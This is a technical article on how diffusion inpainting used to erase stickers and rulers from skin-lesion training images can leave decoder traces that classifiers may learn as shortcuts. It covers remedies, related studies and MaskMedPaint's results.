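Suppose skin has a brightness of 170 or 190, equally often, and noise adds or subtracts 6, also equally often. The code records the skin's brightness but not the noise. When the code indicates 190, the original pixel was either 184 or 196. If training penalises the squared error, the decoder's best output is 190, which gives a squared error of 36 every time. Outputting 196 would be right half the time, but the average squared error would be 72. The decoder therefore removes the noise by outputting the average of all the originals that fit the code.

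The law of total variance expresses the same idea, with x for the original pixel and z for the code:

Var(x) = Var(E[x|z]) + E[Var(x|z)]

Here E[ ] means an average, not the encoder. In the example, the total variance is 136, of which 100 comes from the difference between the two skin tones and 36 from the noise. The decoder's output has only the variance from the skin tones.

This argument is a simplification, because developers also train these decoders to produce sharp, realistic images, which can add invented detail. Nebioglu and colleagues found grid-like patterns in the spectra of inpainted images, which a loss of noise alone would not produce. Chen, Xi and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Data Alignment Makes AI-Generated Image Detector Easier Generalizable*, found more fine detail in redrawn images than in the originals. They think JPEG compression had probably removed fine detail from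 the originals and the decoder had put some back. A medical archive could therefore show a shift in either direction, depending on how it stores its images, and a classifier could use either shift to tell edited images from unedited ones.

### What the trace could do in training

Using latent diffusion to remove the stickers from the 8,973 benign images in the skin archive, while leaving all other images unchanged, would put the decoder's trace only in benign images. The trace would then provide the same 0.095 bits of information about the diagnosis as the stickers did, even if dermatologists could not find any of the fills. This is an inference from the measurements above, not an experimental result.

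Such a shortcut would be harder to deal with than a grey oval. The trace is in the lesion as well as the surrounding skin, so cropping the image or hiding the background would not remove it. A heatmap that highlighted the lesion would look reassuring even if the classifier was responding to missing noise there. Hiding the mask better would not help either, because the classifier could detect that the image had gone through the decoder without locating the fill.

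The effect in a clinic would depend on how the clinic prepared its images. Untouched photographs have no trace, so the classifier would treat them all like the archive's sticker-free images, which are more often malignant than the archive as a whole, and would probably give too many false alarms. If the clinic inpainted stickers before diagnosis, a melanoma beside a sticker would carry the trace, and the classifier might classify it as benign, which is the error that inpainting the training images was meant to prevent.

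Resizing offers some protection because shrinking an image from 512 to 224 pixels on each side merges about five pixels into one. This reduces independent noise by more than half, so missing noise is harder to notice. It is not known whether enough of the trace survives to affect a diagnosis.

### Training on matched reconstructions

Research on recognising generated images shows that a network easily learns the trace when nothing else separates two classes. In *Aligned Datasets Improve Detection of Latent Diffusion-Generated Images*, Sundara Rajan, Ojha and colleagues (2024) passed 179,257 photographs through the encoder and decoder of a latent diffusion model, with no diffusion steps in between. Each reconstruction was the same size as its original and looked almost identical to it. They trained all layers of a ResNet-50 to tell the originals from the reconstructions.

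They tested it on pictures from six image generators and on new photographs, setting the threshold so that the network wrongly flagged 5% of the photographs. The amount of training data made a difference, but even a small set was enough to learn from:

| Originals and reconstructions in training | Generated pictures recognised |
|---|---|
| 1,000 of each | 83.4% |
| 10,000 of each | 98.1% |
| 50,000 of each | 99.6% |
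| 100,000 of each | 99.7% |

The skin archive's 8,973 sticker images would be close to the second row. The subject of the pictures seems to matter little. In another experiment, Sundara Rajan and colleagues trained a network on abstract patterns drawn by short computer programs, and it still recognised at least 98% of the pictures from each generator, although it also wrongly flagged 15% of real photographs. If a network can learn the trace from abstract patterns and find it in photographs, it could probably learn it from skin images too.

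The trace is less reliable after further processing. When the researchers randomly compressed, resized, blurred and recoloured the test pictures, the share that the network recognised fell from 99.3% to 86.5% for Stable Diffusion and from 94.9% to 61.3% for Playground, another generator. The network also recognised only 9.6% of pictures from FLUX.1-dev, whose decoder is very different. This difference between generators would not stop a medical classifier from learning the trace, since a research group would normally clean its whole archive with one inpainting model.

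The network also learned to treat traces of WebP compression as a sign of a real photograph, because some of the originals had them and the reconstructions did not. In an archive where one clinic's camera or file format leaves a similar mark, inpainting would remove it from the edited images only.

These experiments show that a network can learn the trace, but they don't show that a diagnostic classifier would. The ResNet-50 had nothing else to learn from, while a skin classifier can also use the lesion. In Plumb and colleagues' tests on COCO, some strong correlations never became shortcuts.

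### Keeping the original pixels, or redrawing every image

One remedy is to paste the original pixels back outside the mask after inpainting:

x' = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ D(denoise(E(x), m))

Pasting the original pixels back outside the mask restores the edit formula and completely removes the trace from the unmasked area. The fill keeps its trace, however, and now lies next to real camera noise, which may make the outline of the mask easier to find. *DinoLizer* tested a network that marks the inpainted part of a picture, and its F1 score was 0.72 when the surroundings were original and 0.53 when the decoder had redrawn them.

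The alternative is to send every training image through the encoder and decoder, whether or not it contains a sticker, so that the decoder's trace is the same in both classes. The filled areas can still be detectable, because they also contain traces of the diffusion steps. Training *DinoLizer* to treat redrawn and inpainted areas as separate classes raised its average F1 score from 0.60 to 0.64, so the two kinds of trace are at least partly distinguishable.

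Redrawing every image also removes detail. *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images* (2024) added generator artefacts to real training photographs in increasing amounts. Any amount lowered accuracy in telling aircraft models apart, while accuracy on ImageNet's broader categories barely fell until the artefacts were fairly strong. Judging a mole by its thin pigment lines is probably more like telling aircraft models apart. A classifier trained only on redrawn images would also need redrawn images in the clinic, which means altering the image of every lesion before diagnosis.

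Chen and colleagues developed a compromise, though their aim was to train better detectors. They copy the finest detail from the original into the reconstruction and then blend the two images. The result is closer to the original than a plain reconstruction, but they deliberately keep some of the decoder's trace, which their network learned to recognise. For cleaning training data, pasting back the original pixels is simpler and leaves no trace outside the mask.

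Neither remedy replaces the balancing rule from the work on grey boxes. It would probably be safest to inpaint matching regions in the same share of benign and malignant images, using the same model, and then paste the original pixels back outside those regions in every inpainted image.

### The missing test

No study published by early December 2026 appears to have directly tested whether a classifier retrained on diffusion-inpainted images uses the decoder's trace. Nauta and colleagues ran a check with random ellipses, but it used an older kind of inpainting network and concerned only the filled area.

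The closest evidence comes from Qraitem and colleagues, who trained classifiers on mixtures of real photographs and images that Stable Diffusion 1.4 generated from text. The classes were small dogs, big dogs, land birds and water birds, and the background was the shortcut. The table shows percentage accuracy on real photographs.

| Training | Worst group | Average of all groups |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs only | 30.6 | 68.1 |
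| Real photographs plus a balanced synthetic set | 48.9 | 76.8 |
| Synthetic pictures added to even out the groups | 59.5 | 75.6 |
| Balanced synthetic set first, then real photographs | 72.6 | 83.4 |

Training on mixtures of real and synthetic pictures helped, but less than training on them in separate stages. In the networks trained on mixtures, the internal features of real and synthetic pictures formed two distinct clusters, which suggests that these networks processed the two kinds differently. In some synthetic pictures, the heatmaps highlighted generation errors, such as a dog's paw with three toes. But the synthetic pictures were generated whole and also differed from photographs in composition and style, so the results cannot isolate the effect of the decoder's trace.

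*Do Synthetic Brain MRIs Reliably Improve Tumour Classification?* (2026) suggests that a classifier may learn signals specific to generated scans instead of features of the tumour, but does not test this explanation. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) adds faint noise to every pixel of skin images and chest X-rays, links the noise to one class in training, and balances it in the test set. Replacing the noise with a pass through an encoder and decoder would test whether a classifier learns the traces that this pass leaves across the image.

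Anyone who has already retrained a classifier on inpainted images could run a simpler check. They could pass untouched test images through the encoder and decoder without inpainting, and see whether the classifier's predictions shift towards the class whose training images were inpainted. The original classifier would serve as a control, since its predictions may also shift if the decoder blurs useful detail.

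### Repainting the background with MaskMedPaint

Diffusion inpainting can also add variety where plain covering would leave a blank. Jin, Gerych and Ghassemi (2024), in *MaskMedPaint*, repaint everything except the object, so that images from one source take on the backgrounds of another:

1. Train Stable Diffusion 1.5 further on the labelled source images, with the class name in each text prompt.
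2. Collect about 100 unlabelled images from the place where the classifier will be used. Erase the lesion, bird or other object from each with LaMa, an inpainting network, and teach the diffusion model a made-up word for the backgrounds that remain.
3. Protect the object in each source image with a mask and repaint the rest, using a prompt that contains the class name and the made-up word.
4. Train the classifier on the original and the repainted images.

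The shortcut in the skin experiment is extreme, since all 228 malignant training images have a ruler and none of the 811 benign ones do. The test set has 70 images for each combination of diagnosis and ruler presence. In the table, "reversed" means the combinations absent from training, such as melanomas without rulers. The chest X-ray test images come from a different American hospital than the training images, and their scores are AUCs. The other scores are accuracies in percent.

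| Training | Skin, as in training | Skin, reversed | Chest X-rays | Waterbirds, reversed | Camera traps, grey to colour | Camera traps, night to day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original images | 93.0 | 14.6 | 49.0 | 26.4 | 28.6 | 17.0 |
| CutMix | 92.5 | 14.7 | 44.8 | 30.6 | 21.0 | 19.9 |
| MixUp | 94.8 | 12.3 | 52.4 | 32.0 | 22.2 | 17.9 |
| Background covered | 67.1 | 38.5 | 45.9 | 31.0 | 20.2 | 17.4 |
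| ALIA | 94.0 | 10.6 | 49.8 | 25.0 | 25.4 | 15.5 |
| LADS | 88.3 | 18.3 | 52.1 | 73.2 | 50.8 | 20.4 |
| MaskMedPaint | 74.6 | 34.4 | 54.6 | 57.1 | 39.9 | 33.3 |

ALIA also edits images with a diffusion model, but guides it with automatically written descriptions. LADS shifts the image's features towards a text description of the new setting, without changing the pixels.

Repainting more than doubled accuracy on the reversed skin images, but 34.4% is still worse than guessing. Covering the background did slightly better, though the difference is well within the uncertainty. Neither method improved diagnosis much overall. Accuracy averaged across the two equal halves of the skin test set was 53.8% with the original training images, 52.8% with covered backgrounds and 54.5% with MaskMedPaint. Gains on unfamiliar combinations were mostly offset by losses on familiar ones. Jin and colleagues' reference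 classifier, trained on a broader set of images, averaged 68.5%.

The repainted images help explain this. The diffusion model added a ruler to 39.3% of the benign images and removed it from 46.9% of the malignant ones. If the training set contained each original and one repainted copy, rulers would appear in 77% of the malignant images and 20% of the benign ones, so a ruler would remain a strong clue to malignancy. The prompts may be partly responsible, because the model learned the word "malignant" in the first step from images that all had rulers, and the repainting prompt contains the same word. The word could also bring in other background features of the malignant images that nobody counted.

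The decoder's trace is less of a concern here because both classes go through the same procedure. If each class has the same number of copies per original, the trace alone does not help predict the diagnosis.

The results on ordinary photographs were better. On reversed Waterbirds images, accuracy rose from 26.4% to 57.1%, with no loss on familiar combinations. On the night-to-day test, MaskMedPaint was clearly the best method. Covering the background failed on the camera-trap images, probably because the segmentation program missed animals hidden in vegetation, so the mask covered them. The gain on chest X-rays was small, and an AUC of 54.6 is of little practical use.

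Adding 2,500 repainted Waterbirds images helped about as much as adding 100 real photographs of the missing combinations of bird and background. MaskMedPaint already needs about 100 unlabelled photographs from the new setting. With only 10 or 20, the diffusion model tended to memorise them. A group that can get a specialist to label its 100 images should therefore try training on them directly. Jin and colleagues also recommend using real images wherever possible.

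### What remains after a clean removal

Even a fill with no detectable trace would leave clues to the erased object in the rest of the image. *Corner Cases* shows how much those clues can reveal. Its pipeline masked the labelled objects in ImageNet's validation photographs, widened the masks and erased the objects with LaMa, which works on pixels instead of a compressed representation. It then tested whether a ConvNeXt classifier could identify the missing objects.

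With the objects erased, the classifier still recognised some categories well, including snorkel, volleyball, gondola and geyser. For others, such as Chihuahua and box turtle, it depended much more on the object. It had not been retrained on the emptied images, so it could not have learned to use traces of the inpainting. Its clues must have come from the surroundings, or from objects that the program had not erased because the annotators had missed them. Categories whose objects are usually small or off-centre tended to be easier to recognise from the background, although the correlation was weak.

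To measure how strong these clues were, the researchers pasted dogs and turtles onto emptied backgrounds from the most recognisable categories. When the animal was in the centre and filled a quarter of the image, ConvNeXt's accuracy was 83.2% on the animal's own emptied background and 45.4% on the misleading one. These figures dropped to 57.4% and 8.2% when the animal filled only a sixteenth of the image, and to 38.6% and 1.0% when an animal of that size was placed in a corner.

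An inpainting network may even strengthen such clues because it fills the hole with more of what surrounds it, for example by replacing a volleyball with more of the court.
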